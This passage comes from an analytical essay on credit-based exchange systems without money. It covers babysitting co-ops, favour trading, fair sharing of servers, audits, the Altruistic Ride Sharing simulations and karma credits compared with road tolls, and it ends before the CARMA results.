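The benefit comes partly at the expense of others. If half of the 20 households open a second account each, while the group still has 50 credits and everyone keeps a threshold of five, those with two accounts get 94% of their requests met and those with one get 67%. The average falls slightly, from 83% to 80%. The incentive to cheat also grows. The first household to open a second account gained 15 percentage points, but an honest household that opens one after half the group has done so would gain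 about 27. Kash and colleagues therefore advise designers to act before the practice spreads.

A designer can't stop people from opening more than one account unless the system ties accounts to something like a credit card, but the designer can make accounts harder to open. A computer network, for example, might require anyone opening an account to solve a time-consuming puzzle. Accounts don't have to be much harder to open, because few members gain much from an extra one if the supply of credits is about right.

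A few people with many accounts can raise total welfare. They reach their thresholds quickly and stop competing for work, and they nearly always have credits to spend, which gives others a chance to earn. In one example, a fifth of members hold fake accounts, and total welfare rises once they have two extra accounts each. But honest members are worse off than before until the cheats have at least eight. If members are otherwise alike, the designer can do better by adjusting the supply of credits, without any fake accounts.

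Fake accounts also lower the credit supply at which the system crashes. In an example with 10,000 members, Kash and colleagues find that the system crashes between 10.25 and 10.5 credits per member. If one member in five adds a single fake account, it crashes at 9.5, a supply that would have been nearly ideal without the fake accounts. The designer can make matters worse by mistaking the fake accounts for newcomers and issuing more credits to match.

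### Collusion and fresh starts

Collusion mostly helps here, although it is usually a problem for designers. If the Archers and the Bells pool their credits, either household can go out as long as the pair has a credit. They run out less often and need a smaller reserve, so they volunteer less and leave others more chances to earn credits. According to Kash and colleagues, outsiders tend to gain as well. The main danger is again a crash, because a pair that needs fewer credits has the same effect as an increase in supply. The remedy is to issue fewer credits.

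These results hold only if members do the jobs themselves. If colluders can pass jobs to one another, as with computing tasks, each serves as a fake account for the others. The price must also be fixed, because otherwise the only members able to provide a service could agree to charge more for it. Another assumption is that colluders share fairly, but two members who could always trust each other to do that would have little need for credits.

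Much of the benefit of pooling comes from borrowing, so Kash and colleagues suggest that the system itself could offer loans with interest. But loans would encourage whitewashing, in which a member in debt leaves and rejoins under another name.

A member gains from whitewashing whenever a newcomer's position is better than her own, so free starting credits encourage it too. Kash and colleagues would start everyone at zero and forbid debt, so that nobody can be worse off than a newcomer. But an honest newcomer then has to do work for others before she can ask for anything, even if she joined because she needs a sitter this week.

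Starting new members at zero also lowers the average number of credits per household. If five households with no credits join the existing 20, the average falls from 2.5 to 2. To compensate, the designer can lower the price of an evening's babysitting from 1 credit to 0.8. If the group grew steadily, prices would then fall steadily, so nobody would gain by putting off work in the hope of better pay later. Members might put off asking for a sitter until the price drops, but waiting is little use to someone who needs one for a wedding on Saturday.

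### Two people trading favours

Similar trade-offs arise between just two people. In a model by the economist Markus Möbius, each of two partners occasionally gets a chance to do the other a favour that benefits the recipient more than it burdens the giver. Only the person with the chance knows about it, so if she does nothing, her partner can't tell whether she refused or had no chance to help.

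The simplest solution is to use chips. Each partner starts with a few, hands the other one chip for each favour received, and can't receive any more favours once they have run out. Suppose two neighbours have six chips between them and equally frequent chances to help. In the long run, every division of the chips from 6–0 to 0–6 is equally likely, so one favour in seven doesn't happen because the person who needs it has no chips. With more chips, fewer favours would be missed, but a neighbour who already has many chips has little reason to reveal that she can help. If the partners are patient enough, a chip system can come as close as they like to the best possible outcome.

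Less patient partners can do better than a strict exchange of one chip per favour. Hauser and Hopenhayn, in *Trading Favors*, let the rate of exchange vary with how much each partner is already owed, and let claims grow or shrink over time. In an earlier version, also titled *Trading favors*, Hopenhayn and Hauser (2004) found that in the best equilibrium, how many future favours a favour now is worth varies systematically with the history of the relationship. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, find that partners can do better than with simple favour exchange if the size of a favour owed declines after neutral periods.

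Friends who don't keep strict count of old favours may therefore be behaving sensibly. It is harder to see how a large group could do the same, because the exchange rate between two partners can depend on their whole history, while a credit that passes from member to member has to be worth the same to whoever accepts it. A group could shrink all balances a little each month, but these models cover only pairs and don't show that this would help.

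### What no rule can achieve

So far members have chosen only whether to serve. In many systems they also report how much they need, and then a different problem appears. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, consider members who each contribute a fixed amount to a shared pool, such as university departments that share computer servers. In every round the departments report how many servers they need and a rule divides the pool. A department gains one unit of benefit from each server it receives, up to the number it needs. A designer might want the rule to have four properties:

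- It is *anonymous* if it ignores who the members are, so that two departments that swap reports also swap allocations.
- It is *strategyproof* if no department can ever gain by misreporting its needs, whatever the others report.
- It is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can receive more without somebody else losing. Here this means that no server goes to waste while a department is short.
- It is *credit-fair* if departments that lend servers have priority in getting them back later.

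The last property needs a ledger of credits, in which every department starts at zero. A department that uses less than it contributed can't lose credits and can gain at most the difference. One that uses more than it contributed can lose credits but not gain any. If the other departments together use more than they contributed, the lender must gain at least as many credits as the excess. The total number of credits must never grow. A department that isn't in debt can always use at least its own contribution, and one in debt can lose at most what it owes from that contribution. No department may receive more than its contribution plus its balance while another still wants servers and has received less than its own contribution plus balance.

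Zahedi and Freeman use a five-round example to prove that no rule has all four properties. In it, Astronomy, Biology and Chemistry contribute one server each. The table lists their needs and allocations in that order. An allocation of 1.5 servers means one server and a 50% chance of a second.

| Round | Needs | If all are honest | If Astronomy reports 0 in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
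| 2 | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 1.5, 0, 1.5 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Astronomy's total | | 4 | 4.5 |

Efficiency, anonymity and credit fairness together determine all these allocations. If Astronomy is honest, it uses its own server in round 1 and Chemistry lends one to Biology, so Chemistry has priority for the spare server in round 2. If Astronomy pretends to need nothing, it gives up a server it could have used in round 1, but it then has the same priority as Chemistry and gains half a server in round 2. Biology also borrows twice as much, so it is still in debt in round 5 and Astronomy gets all three servers instead of two. In total, Astronomy gives up one server and gains one and a half.

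Astronomy has to make a real sacrifice in round 1, and it comes out ahead only because later needs happen to work in its favor. Zahedi and Freeman design a rule, LendRecoup, that is anonymous, efficient and credit-fair, and they prove that no member can gain by misreporting within a single round. To gain over several rounds, a member needs a good forecast of what everyone will want later. Departments with predictable deadlines might have one, but most babysitting households wouldn't. It is not known whether the theorem still holds without anonymity.

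A designer who insists on honesty has to give up something else. If every department keeps its own server, nobody has a reason to lie or owes anyone anything, but servers stand idle while other departments wait. A rule that divides each round fairly and ignores past rounds is strategyproof and efficient, but lenders may get nothing back. In one example, three members each need six units over three rounds. Under this rule, two of them receive four units each, while the third lends everything for two rounds and receives only one. LendRecoup gives each member three.

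Zahedi and Freeman also simulated 50 members over 500 rounds, with needs taken from the records of a Google computer cluster. Two earlier rules, which favour whoever has received least so far, left about 36% of members worse off than if they had never shared, although the worst-off member typically lost only about 4%. LendRecoup left nobody worse off and produced the same total benefit. The simulated members reported their needs truthfully, so the comparison shows how fair the rules are but not how well they work when members lie.

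### Checking claims after the fact

Another way to keep members honest is to check some of their claims. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, study a planner who gives a single resource to one member in each round. Members report their need on a scale from 0 to 1, and the planner doesn't know beforehand how needy each member tends to be. After giving the resource away, the planner can pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true need, but can't take the resource back. The planner uses no credits and can punish members only by excluding them from future rounds.

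The simplest scheme gives the resource to whoever reports the greatest need, audits each winner with probability *p*, and expels anyone who lied. A member who lies gains at most 1 now and risks losing everything she expects to receive later, so she will be honest as long as *p* times her expected future benefit is at least 1. Members with little left to gain may still lie, but this has little effect on the total. Compared with always serving the neediest member, a group of *n* members loses a total benefit of at most *n*(*n* − 1)/*p*, however long the scheme runs. For four members and a 10% audit rate, the limit is 120, which is a weak guarantee over 1,000 rounds but a strong one over a million.

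A fixed audit rate wastes audits on members who have too much to lose by cheating, and results in too few audits near the end, when nobody has much to lose. Dai and colleagues therefore design AdaAudit, which audits more often as the end approaches and audits rare winners more often than frequent ones. The planner has to estimate how often each member wins, and members could distort this estimate by misreporting. Other members can flag an estimate they think is biased, and Dai and colleagues prove that it is in their interest to do so. The loss is then at most *n*², and the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

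That is a big improvement over a very large number of rounds but not over a small one. Suppose four members win equally often and at least one of them always has a need of 0.5 or more. Under the paper's formula, the probability of an audit is 544 divided by the number of rounds left, capped at 100%. Over 1,000 rounds, the planner would audit almost nine winners in ten. Over a million, it would make about 4,600 audits, plus some extra ones while it is still estimating how often each member wins. A fixed audit rate would need 750,000 audits to guarantee the same maximum loss of 16. AdaAudit therefore suits a computer cluster that handles requests all day better than a babysitting group that arranges two evenings a week.

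AdaAudit's guarantee is also weaker in that Dai and colleagues prove only that an equilibrium with low losses exists, whereas with a fixed audit rate the limit on losses holds in every equilibrium. They also show that no scheme can keep losses low over a long period without audits.

Audits only work for claims that can be checked. A group can find out whether the Dunns went to a wedding, but not how much they would have minded missing it. Dai and colleagues partly address this by extending their results to audits that are noisy or that members can partly distort. Expulsion also has to be permanent, because a household that can rejoin under another name has little to fear from an audit. A group that relies on audits therefore still has to know who its members are.

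## Simulations of ride sharing with altruism points

Car journeys vary more than evenings of babysitting. Who can give whom a lift depends on where everybody is going that day, one driver can take several passengers, and each extra passenger makes the journey longer for the others. Proving anything about such a detailed system is hard, so designers usually simulate it.

Altruistic Ride Sharing (ARS), which Singh and colleagues first posted in October 2025 and later revised, is a design for sharing short car journeys within a city. Members alternate between driving and riding without exchanging money, and a reciprocity score measured in "altruism points" determines who drives. Singh and colleagues present ARS as a practical alternative to profit-driven services, but all their evidence comes from simulations.

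### How the score determines who drives

Every member has a score between 0 and 1. A driver who gives someone a lift gains

α × (passenger's score) × (detour / longest detour allowed),

where α is a constant that sets the scale. The passenger loses points, on a scale set by a second constant, β. In the published settings, α is 0.5 and β is 0.7.

The system assigns roles each day. A member with a score of 0.2 or less has to drive. For everyone else, the role is random one time in ten. The rest of the time, the chance of riding is the member's score divided by the highest score that day. If a random role is equally likely to be driver or passenger, a member with a score *s* above 0.2 rides with probability

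0.05 + 0.9 × *s* / (highest score).

Suppose a driver with a score of 0.15 picks up a passenger with a score of 0.6, and the detour is half the maximum allowed. The driver gains 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 points, which raises her score to 0.30. If the highest score the next day is 0.9, her chance of getting a ride is 0.05 + 0.30, or 35%. A member with a score of 0.6 has a 65% chance, and the member with 0.9 has a 95% chance.

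This is a looser version of the lowest-balance rule. Members with low scores do most of the driving, but even the member with the highest score drives one day in twenty. Members can't easily hoard points because those with high scores ride as passengers nearly every day, even if they would rather save their points.

The formula for the driver's gain is odder. If the driver in the example had made the longest detour allowed, she would have gained 0.30 points instead of 0.15, and her chance of riding the next day would be 50%. The larger gain is fair compensation for her trouble, but it also means that a driver who cares about points should prefer passengers who are out of her way. She should also prefer passengers with high scores, because she gains half as many points for driving a passenger with a score of 0.3 as for driving one with 0.6, even when the drive is the same.

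The role rule divides by the highest score, so its results depend on how far apart the scores are and hardly at all on how high they are. If scores start evenly spread between 0 and 1, about 47% of members ride on the first day and 53% drive, or 1.12 drivers per passenger. The first version of the paper reports average ratios of roughly 1.1 to 1.2 over whole simulations, so the rule seems to keep the two roles in balance. But if 100 members all had the same score, say 0.7, each would have a 95% chance of riding. About five would drive, and with four passenger seats each they could take at most 20 of the other 95. This resembles a crash, except that the rule excuses members from working, whereas in a crash they refuse to. The scores would then spread out again, because the few who got a lift would lose points and their drivers would gain them.

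The total number of points can change. The gain and the loss have separate constants, so a passenger may not lose exactly what the driver gains. The limits at 0 and 1 also create and destroy points. A driver at 0.95 who earns 0.15 keeps only 0.05, and a passenger at 0.25 who should lose 0.30 loses only 0.25. In the models of Kash and colleagues, the designer can fix the supply of credits, but in ARS the supply depends on who is near a limit.

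### How the simulated drivers learn

The role rule determines who drives, so the drivers decide only whom to pick up. Singh and colleagues train them with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many simulated drivers try choices, receive a numerical reward for each, and gradually shift towards those with higher rewards.

The simulated city is a grid of 15 by 15 cells that covers 3.6 by 4.2 kilometres. A driver receives 28 numbers: two for her position, one for her role, and 25 showing where passengers are waiting in the block of cells around her, an area of about 1.2 by 1.4 kilometres. She can pick up one of the passengers in this block or decline them all.

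In the revised version, all drivers share one learned policy, called ORACLE. A single neural network evaluates the situation from the point of view of the driver who is choosing, so each driver's experience improves the choices of all the others. The older methods that Singh and colleagues compare it with train a separate policy for each driver, which takes more computation.

With the published weights, the reward for picking up a passenger is

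tanh(0.4 × passenger's direct distance − 0.6 × driver's detour + points gained),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 without changing the order. A driver who sees passengers nearby and declines them all receives tanh(0.1). The designers describe this payment as a way to discourage inactivity, but a driver whose best pickup is worth less than 0.1 does better to decline.

The points change the driver's immediate decision only in marginal cases. Suppose distances are in kilometres, the passenger is going 2 kilometres, the detour is 1 kilometre, and the driver gains 0.15 points. Her reward before squeezing is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.35. Without the points it is 0.2, which is still better than the 0.1 she gets for not taking the passenger, so she would take the passenger anyway. With a detour of 1.3 kilometres, the reward would be 0.02 without points and 0.17 with them, so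 the points would change her decision.

Points can even lead a driver to accept a pickup that increases total driving. If a passenger with a score of 0.9 is going 1 kilometre, and picking him up takes the longest allowed detour of 1.2 kilometres, the driver gains 0.45 points. Her reward is 0.13, so she accepts, and the group drives 200 metres further than if both had taken their own cars.

A simulated driver is altruistic even without points, because the distance she saves her passenger counts towards her own reward. A real driver who cared that much about her passengers might not need points. To find out what the points add, a researcher could rerun the simulation with the last term of the reward set to zero. The researcher could also take the passenger's distance out of the reward to see whether selfish drivers would still stop.

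The simulated drivers also value points for their own sake. Unlike members with a threshold, a driver can't stop working once it has enough points, because its own score isn't among the 28 numbers it observes. It can't distinguish a score of 0.1, where it needs points to ride again, from a score of 0.99, where it can gain almost nothing.

Since everyone shares one policy, no driver can be greedier or lazier than the rest. Nobody in the simulations fails to turn up, takes a fake passenger, or pretends that her car has broken down when she has to drive, and nobody can open a second account.

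ARS has some built-in protection against the simplest kind of free riding. A member who only wants lifts will use up her points and then have to drive. If she declines every passenger, her score stays low and she has to drive again the next day. She can gain at most her starting score's worth of lifts, provided she can't leave and rejoin under another identity. But the penalty is mild, because she only has to drive herself to work, as she would have done without the scheme.

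### Joining and leaving

Some simulations keep the same members throughout, while others let members drop out and return. In the latter, a member's chance of dropping out on a given day falls steeply as her score rises from zero, and more gently above a threshold. A member who has dropped out keeps her score, and her chance of returning on any given day is 1 minus the chance of dropping out at that score.

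The chance that someone new joins depends on several multipliers. It rises once 30% of potential members belong and falls above 85% because of congestion. The average score has a small effect, with a multiplier that runs from 0.8 when everyone's score is 0 to 1.2 when everyone's score is 1. The urgency multiplier can triple the chance.

Singh and colleagues use this model to measure how well ARS brings back members who leave. Their "reintegration score" combines how many return, how quickly, and how long they stay. ORACLE scores 89.4, with about 99% of dropouts returning after an average of 1.1 days. The designers take this as evidence of a resilient community.

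Most of that result follows from the assumptions. In the model, a member with a 9% chance of dropping out on a given day has a 91% chance of returning on each day she is away, so her average absence is 1/0.91, or 1.1 days, which is closer to a day off than to leaving. No simulated member leaves because she waited half an hour for a lift, or because she drove all week and then couldn't find a driver when she needed one, and a member with a high score is unlikely to leave even if the system has served her badly.

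Newcomers also add points to ARS, although its designers call it a closed system. Early joiners start with higher scores than later ones, and some newcomers receive a bonus meant to mimic the fear of missing out. These starting points are created when the newcomer joins, and any newcomer who starts above 0.2 may get a lift before giving one.

### What the simulations found

The journeys come from records of New York taxi trips during one hour of January 2016. Singh and colleagues simulate groups of 100, 150 and 200 members for 100 days, with initial scores either spread evenly between 0 and 1 or clustered around 0.5. They repeat each set-up 100 times. The repetitions show that the results don't depend on chance, but every run uses the same rules and the same kind of driver.

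The main finding is that members drive about 20% less in total than if everyone went alone, and the designers infer an equal cut in carbon emissions. Traffic on the grid falls by up to 31.5%, but this figure covers only members' cars and excludes the rest of New York's traffic. With at most 200 travellers in 15 square kilometres, the effect on actual congestion would be too small to notice.

ARS with ORACLE also raises the number of people per car from 1 to 2.10. The table compares it with two older learning methods, MADDPG and MAAC, and with particle swarm optimisation, which looks for the best way to assign all passengers to drivers at once. A route length of 1.27 means the driver travels 27% further than she would alone.

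| Method | People per car | Driver's route length |
|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 2.10 | 1.27 |
| Central optimisation | 2.17 | 1.53 |
| MADDPG | 1.68 | 1.14 |
| MAAC | 1.59 | 1.19 |

ORACLE fills cars almost as well as central optimisation, with much shorter detours. Central optimisation saves the most distance overall because it finds lifts for more passengers, but it needs every request in advance and takes about 100 times as long to compute. ORACLE is therefore more practical for an app that has to answer each request as it arrives.

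These figures also suggest that roughly half of the members still travel alone, if all journeys are about equally long. A car with 1.1 passengers keeps 1.1 other cars off the road but drives 0.27 of a journey further, so it saves about 0.83 of a journey. A 20% saving therefore requires about 24 such cars for every 100 travellers, carrying 26 or 27 passengers.

Sharing also makes journeys longer. In the first version of the paper, the average journey took about 10 minutes without sharing and 14 to 15 minutes with ARS, an increase of between 38% and 50%. With central optimisation, it took about 12 to 13 minutes. Singh and colleagues call this advantage of central optimisation misleading, arguing that longer journeys reflect fuller cars and so are better for the community. But the community consists of the passengers and drivers, who spend about four more minutes in the car. Whether 20% less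 driving is worth the extra time depends on how much they dislike the delay, which the simulation does not measure.

The savings are also uneven. Singh and colleagues report Gini coefficients, which run from 0 if everyone benefits equally to 1 if one member gets everything. In one case the coefficient is 0.471 for distance saved and 0.235 for the benefits of lighter traffic. A coefficient of 0.471 would result if 53% of members shared the savings equally and the rest got nothing. The distance coefficient covers "positive" savings, so it may leave out members who drove further than before.

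The designers also find that a high score predicts larger benefits later (*p* = 0.0038), and they conclude that differences in altruism help to explain the inequality. The link between scores and later benefits is expected under the simulation's role rule, because members with high scores are more likely to ride as passengers, and it is passengers who save distance.

Taxi records are also an awkward choice of data because taxi passengers chose to pay someone else to drive, and many New Yorkers don't own a car, yet ARS makes about half of these passengers drivers. One hour of records also contains few journeys home. Someone who leaves her car behind in the morning needs a lift back in the evening, and a scheme that can't guarantee one will lose passengers.

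### What changed between versions

In the first version, MADDPG chose the pickups, and Singh and colleagues reported that it beat central optimisation "consistently and decisively", with less total driving and fuller cars. In the revised version, ORACLE chooses the pickups and MADDPG is one of the methods it is compared with. Central optimisation now saves the most distance, and its cars hold an average of 2.17 people, compared with 1.68 for MADDPG.

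Other figures also changed between versions. The first version gave ARS a reintegration score of 87.9 when it ran on MADDPG, while the revised version gives 78.2 for the older learning methods. Detours under central optimisation rose from about 30% of a direct journey to 53%. The first version reported more drivers than passengers, but the later figure of 2.10 people per car requires at least 1.1 passengers per driver. The mix of roles may have changed, or the later count may leave out drivers who carried nobody.

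Revisions like these are normal in a young project, and the later results are probably better. But the comparison can reverse when the designers rebuild the simulation, so it isn't robust enough to support fine distinctions between methods. The claim about altruism points stayed the same in both versions, regardless of which method performed better.

### An alternative to profit-driven services?

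None of the comparisons involves a price. The older learning methods use the same points, observations and reward as ORACLE, so comparing them with ORACLE shows which algorithm picks up passengers best under ARS. Central optimisation also includes points in its objective. The only comparison without points is with a system in which nobody shares a car, and almost any ride-sharing scheme would look good beside that.

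The results show that a learned policy can organise lifts well if members drive when told to and care about their passengers. Singh and colleagues did not test whether points would persuade members to drive, because they simulated only members who accept the role they are given.

Unlike the points, a fare gives drivers a reason to choose to drive and lets a passenger in a hurry pay more. When two passengers want the same driver, a taxi app can raise the price until only one still wants the ride. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) uses this situation as an example and proposes that passengers bid non-tradable credits instead. ARS passengers can't bid. The driver's policy chooses between them by distance and points, and a passenger has no way to indicate that they are on the way to hospital.

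The designers' complaint about profit has merit, though. *Development dilemma of ride-sharing* (2024) simulates a commercial platform that offers a discount to customers who share, and finds that sharing can raise social welfare while lowering the platform's revenue, which gives the company a reason to limit sharing. But the complaint applies only when a company sets fares to maximise its revenue. A city or a drivers' co-operative could set fares to reduce traffic, and ARS would have to do better than those fares too.

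### Why members can't buy points

Singh and colleagues do not let members buy points or pay for a higher tier of membership. They argue that scores can be used to assign roles fairly only if they measure what members have contributed. If people could buy points, those with money would stop driving, and nobody would be left to give lifts. Singh and colleagues did not simulate what happens when members can buy points.

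The role rule allows a rough check of the argument. If 100 members have scores evenly spread from 0 to 1, about 53 of them drive. If the 20 members with the lowest scores, who would all have had to drive, buy enough points to reach 0.9, each has an 86% chance of riding, and the number of drivers falls to about 36. That leaves 144 passenger seats for 64 passengers, which is enough if the routes fit, and there might even be fewer cars on the road. But if everybody buys the top score, only about five members drive, and at least 75 of the 95 passengers are left without a lift. The argument is therefore right about unlimited sales, but a small number of sales might do no harm.

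The effect of buying points also depends on who sells them. If the operator sells new points, the total grows. If one member buys 0.2 points from another, the buyer becomes more likely to ride and the seller becomes less likely to by the same amount, so the expected number of drivers doesn't change. This holds as long as both members' scores stay above 0.2 and the highest score doesn't change.

The case against resale is therefore mainly about fairness. *A self-contained karma economy* argues that tradable road credits give some money to people who yield but still leave the wealthy with a systematic advantage. In ride sharing, a member who sold her points would drive more often so that a richer member could drive less. She might welcome the income, but the scheme would then be a paid car service with points as its currency.

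### Simulations that include fares

No published simulation appears to test both altruism points and fares on the same travellers. The closest is *A general equilibrium model for multi-passenger ridesharing systems with stable matching* (2023), which varies the price per unit of distance from 0 to 1.5. When the price is low, many people want to be passengers, but drivers have no incentive to take them. As it rises, more drivers offer lifts. Above 0.5, there are more drivers than the passengers need, and eventually passengers start to leave and the savings in distance shrink.

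The low end of that range is unpaid ride sharing with no record of who has given lifts. It fails for lack of drivers, a shortage that altruism points are meant to fix. ARS assigns people to drive, so the two studies together still don't show whether points would attract enough drivers.

*Integrating Dynamic Ride-Sharing in MATSim* (Nassar, 2023) added ride sharing to a traffic simulation of Upper Austria and paid simulated drivers between €0.10 and €0.80 per kilometre for sharing. Higher pay increased sharing, but only from 0.11% to 0.23% of all trips. Between 68% and 78% of passengers' requests were matched with a driver, while only about 3% to 5% of drivers' offers were matched with a passenger.

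Total driving rose by about 1.5 million kilometres, to roughly 8.2 million. Nassar attributes the increase to the payments, which he says tempted people into cars who would otherwise have travelled some other way, and most of them then drove alone. The payments may not be the cause, because the increase was about the same at every level of pay, and the highest rate led to slightly less driving than the lowest. Nassar did not run the simulation with ride sharing and zero pay, so the increase could instead come from another change made to add ride sharing, such as a new rule for how travellers try out different modes of transport.

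Nassar also found that about half of the passengers had previously walked or cycled. ARS assumes that every passenger would otherwise have driven, although its whole area is small enough to cross by bicycle in about 15 minutes. If half of its passengers would have walked or cycled, the saving in distance would fall from 20% to about 8%, by the same rough arithmetic as before.

A fair test would compare points with fares for the same travellers and journeys, and let travellers refuse to drive under either system. *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach* (2026) comes close to this set-up. It simulates competition between a car pool with fixed fares and a ride-sharing service that adjusts its prices, with the same algorithm matching drivers and passengers in both. Replacing the car pool's fixed fare with a score would provide the comparison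 that ARS lacks. *CARMA* (2022) already makes a similar comparison for roads, between credits for a fast lane and the optimal toll.

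## Simulations of credits against road tolls

Unlike altruism points, the karma mechanism lets members ask for priority by bidding credits, and its designers have compared it directly with a toll.

### How the bidding works

Every member has a balance of credits, which can't fall below zero. When several members want the same scarce resource, each submits a sealed bid no larger than their balance. The highest bidders win, with ties broken at random. The winners pay in credits, which the system shares among the members, so the total number of credits stays the same.

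Suppose the Archers, Bells and Coles all drive to work on the same road, and the fast lane has one place left. The Archers have a flight to catch, the Coles are running late, and the Bells are in no hurry. A driver's urgency is how much worse off they would be if they missed the place.

| Driver | Urgency | Credits before | Bid | Pays | Receives | Credits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archers | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
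| Bells | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Coles | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The Bells could have outbid everyone but had no reason to. Tomorrow they can bid up to 14 credits and the Archers up to 4. The three households' total stays at 24 credits.

If there were two places, the Archers and the Coles would both get one. In the version that Elokda and colleagues describe in their 2025 overview, the system charges each winner the lowest winning bid, which here is 3 credits. It again collects 6 credits and returns 2 to each household, leaving balances of 7, 14 and 3. The shares don't have to be equal. A designer could, for example, give emergency carers a larger share so that they can use the fast lane more often.

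An earlier paper led by Ezzat Elokda, *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, studies contests between two randomly matched members and compares two rules for who receives the winner's bid. Under "pay bid to peer", it goes to the loser. Under "pay bid to society", it goes to all members. The first rule is easier to run because nobody has to collect and redistribute the bids.

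### Why members hold back credits

Credits have no use outside the system, so what a member should bid today depends on what the credits could do for her later. Bidding one more credit raises her chance of winning now but leaves her with less for future contests if she wins. The extra credit is worth bidding if

(increase in her chance of winning) × urgency > expected loss of future benefit.

Suppose bidding one more credit raises a driver's chance of winning by 10 percentage points but loses her an expected 0.3 units of future benefit. She should bid the credit if her urgency is 10, because the expected gain is 1 unit, but keep it if her urgency is 1, because the expected gain is 0.1 units.

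The future value of a credit depends in turn on how much everyone else will bid. The model handles this circularity by using a stationary Nash equilibrium, in which no member can do better by bidding differently, given her urgency and balance. Individual balances still go up and down, but the share of members at each balance and urgency stays the same, so a member can expect tomorrow's competition to look like today's.

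The paper proves that an equilibrium of this kind exists for any whole-number average balance, assuming a very large population. It leaves open whether there is only one and whether members who learn by trial and error would reach it.

*Urgency-aware Optimal Routing in Repeated Games through Artificial Currencies* (2020) had already proposed steering drivers between routes with credits they can neither buy nor exchange. In that model, drivers plan over a fixed period, and the modeller decides how many credits they keep at the end. The karma model has no last day, so members' own plans determine how much they save.

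In the main computed example, members usually have an urgency of 1 and occasionally 10, and they often know a day ahead that an urgent trip is coming. The average balance is 10 credits, and members value each contest 2% less than the one before. In equilibrium, they bid little on ordinary days and more on urgent ones. A member who is short of credits and expects an urgent trip tomorrow bids nothing today. As a result, members with urgent trips tend to have more credits than the rest.

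### How patience and the payment rule change the results

The paper measures efficiency by the average cost of losing a contest. A coin toss is the baseline, and the best possible result comes from an all-knowing planner who always serves the more urgent member. If each member is urgent 10% of the time, the average member's cost per contest is 0.95 units with a coin toss and 0.545 with the planner, so even a perfect system could remove only 43% of the baseline cost.

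There are also two measures of fairness: how evenly members share the wins, and how evenly they share the costs of losing. The benchmark for sharing the wins is strict turn-taking, which favours whoever has won the smallest share of contests so far.

The designers simulated 200 members in 1,000 contests each, ten times for each level of patience. When members were patient, both payment rules were nearly as efficient as the planner, and no one had to reveal their urgency. Both rules also spread wins and costs far more evenly than the planner did.

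Impatient members do worse, especially under pay bid to peer, where they pay each other directly. Members who don't care about the future at all bid everything they have. Under pay bid to peer, one member at a time then ends up with all the credits, and a coin toss decides everyone else's contests. Sharing the payments prevents this and preserves some turn-taking.

The same problem appears in a milder form when members value a benefit 30% less for each contest they must wait, or about half as much after two. Under pay bid to peer, many members then have few credits when they are urgent. Under pay bid to society, where everyone shares the payments, most urgent members can still outbid someone who isn't in a hurry. Pay bid to society did at least as well as pay bid to peer at every level of patience, but the difference was small among patient members, so a system with regular users may not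 need the central account.

Too much patience also causes problems. Members who value the distant future as much as today bid one credit when their need is urgent and nothing otherwise, however many credits they have. Efficiency remains high, but many members with urgent needs have no credits. Since nearly all bids are 0 or 1, someone who has yielded for weeks gains little from it, and wins are shared much less evenly.

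The paper suggests a tax on large balances and tests it on a population where half the members are patient and half are not. Without the tax, the patient members bid slightly less, accumulate credits and win more often. The tax takes 0.005 × (balance)² credits, which is half a credit from someone with 10 credits and 8 credits from someone with 40. Redistributing the tax equally removes most of the gap between the two groups.

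In another test, most members are urgent 10% of the time, while a second group is urgent 50% of the time. The table shows how many of their contests the second group wins.

| Size of the often-urgent group | With karma | With the all-knowing planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of members | 44% | 68% |
| 50% of members | 46% | 60% |

The designers see this as a strength because nobody can get more than their share by having, or claiming, constant emergencies. But a parent who really does have to drive a sick child to hospital several times a week would win fewer than half of her contests, although her need is much greater. The designers could give her a larger share of the redistributed credits, but then somebody would have to verify her need, which the bidding was supposed to make unnecessary.

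All these members bid as well as the model allows. A later experiment tested karma bidding with people, and food banks in the United States use a similar system to bid for donations.

### A fast lane with credits or with a toll

*CARMA*, which Elokda also led, applies the karma mechanism to the morning commute. Commuters pass through a single bottleneck that the operator divides into a fast lane, where traffic flows freely, and a slow lane, where queues can form. They bid credits for the fast lane, and anyone who is outbid or doesn't take part uses the slow one. At the end of each day, the system redistributes the credits. Commuters differ in when they want to arrive and how much their time is worth, which can also change from day to day.

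The 2025 overview gives a simplified version that makes the gains easy to calculate. Every morning, 9,000 drivers use a road that can carry 60 cars a minute, so the rush lasts two and a half hours. They would all like to leave at nine. Each quarter-hour early adds one unit of discomfort, and each quarter-hour late adds four. Without any control, queues build up until every departure time causes 8 units of discomfort, whether drivers sit in a long queue at nine or leave early to avoid it.

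A fifth of the road can be reserved as a fast lane that admits only as many cars as it can carry without a queue. Drivers in that lane still have to spread out over the morning, but they no longer wait, so their average discomfort falls from 8 units to 4. The other four-fifths of drivers are no better or worse off, so the average over all drivers falls by 10%, to 7.2 units. If the whole road were managed this way, the average would fall by 50%. *Karma Priority lanes for fair and efficient bottleneck congestion management* calls it a classical result that congestion falls as the managed lane gets more of the road.

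The saving in discomfort is the same with credits as with tolls. If each unit of discomfort is worth $1 to everyone, a toll that keeps the fast lane moving has to be $8 at nine o'clock and $4 at eight. At these prices, drivers pay as much as they save, so they are no better off than before. The whole benefit goes to the operator, who collects $7,200 a day. If the operator returned the money equally, each driver would gain 80 cents a day. With credits, each driver uses the fast lane one day in five on average and saves 4 units each time, which is also worth 80 cents a day. If all drivers are alike, credits therefore leave them as well off as a toll with equal refunds and better off than a toll without refunds.

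*CARMA*'s own commuters are not all alike, and it reports three main results:

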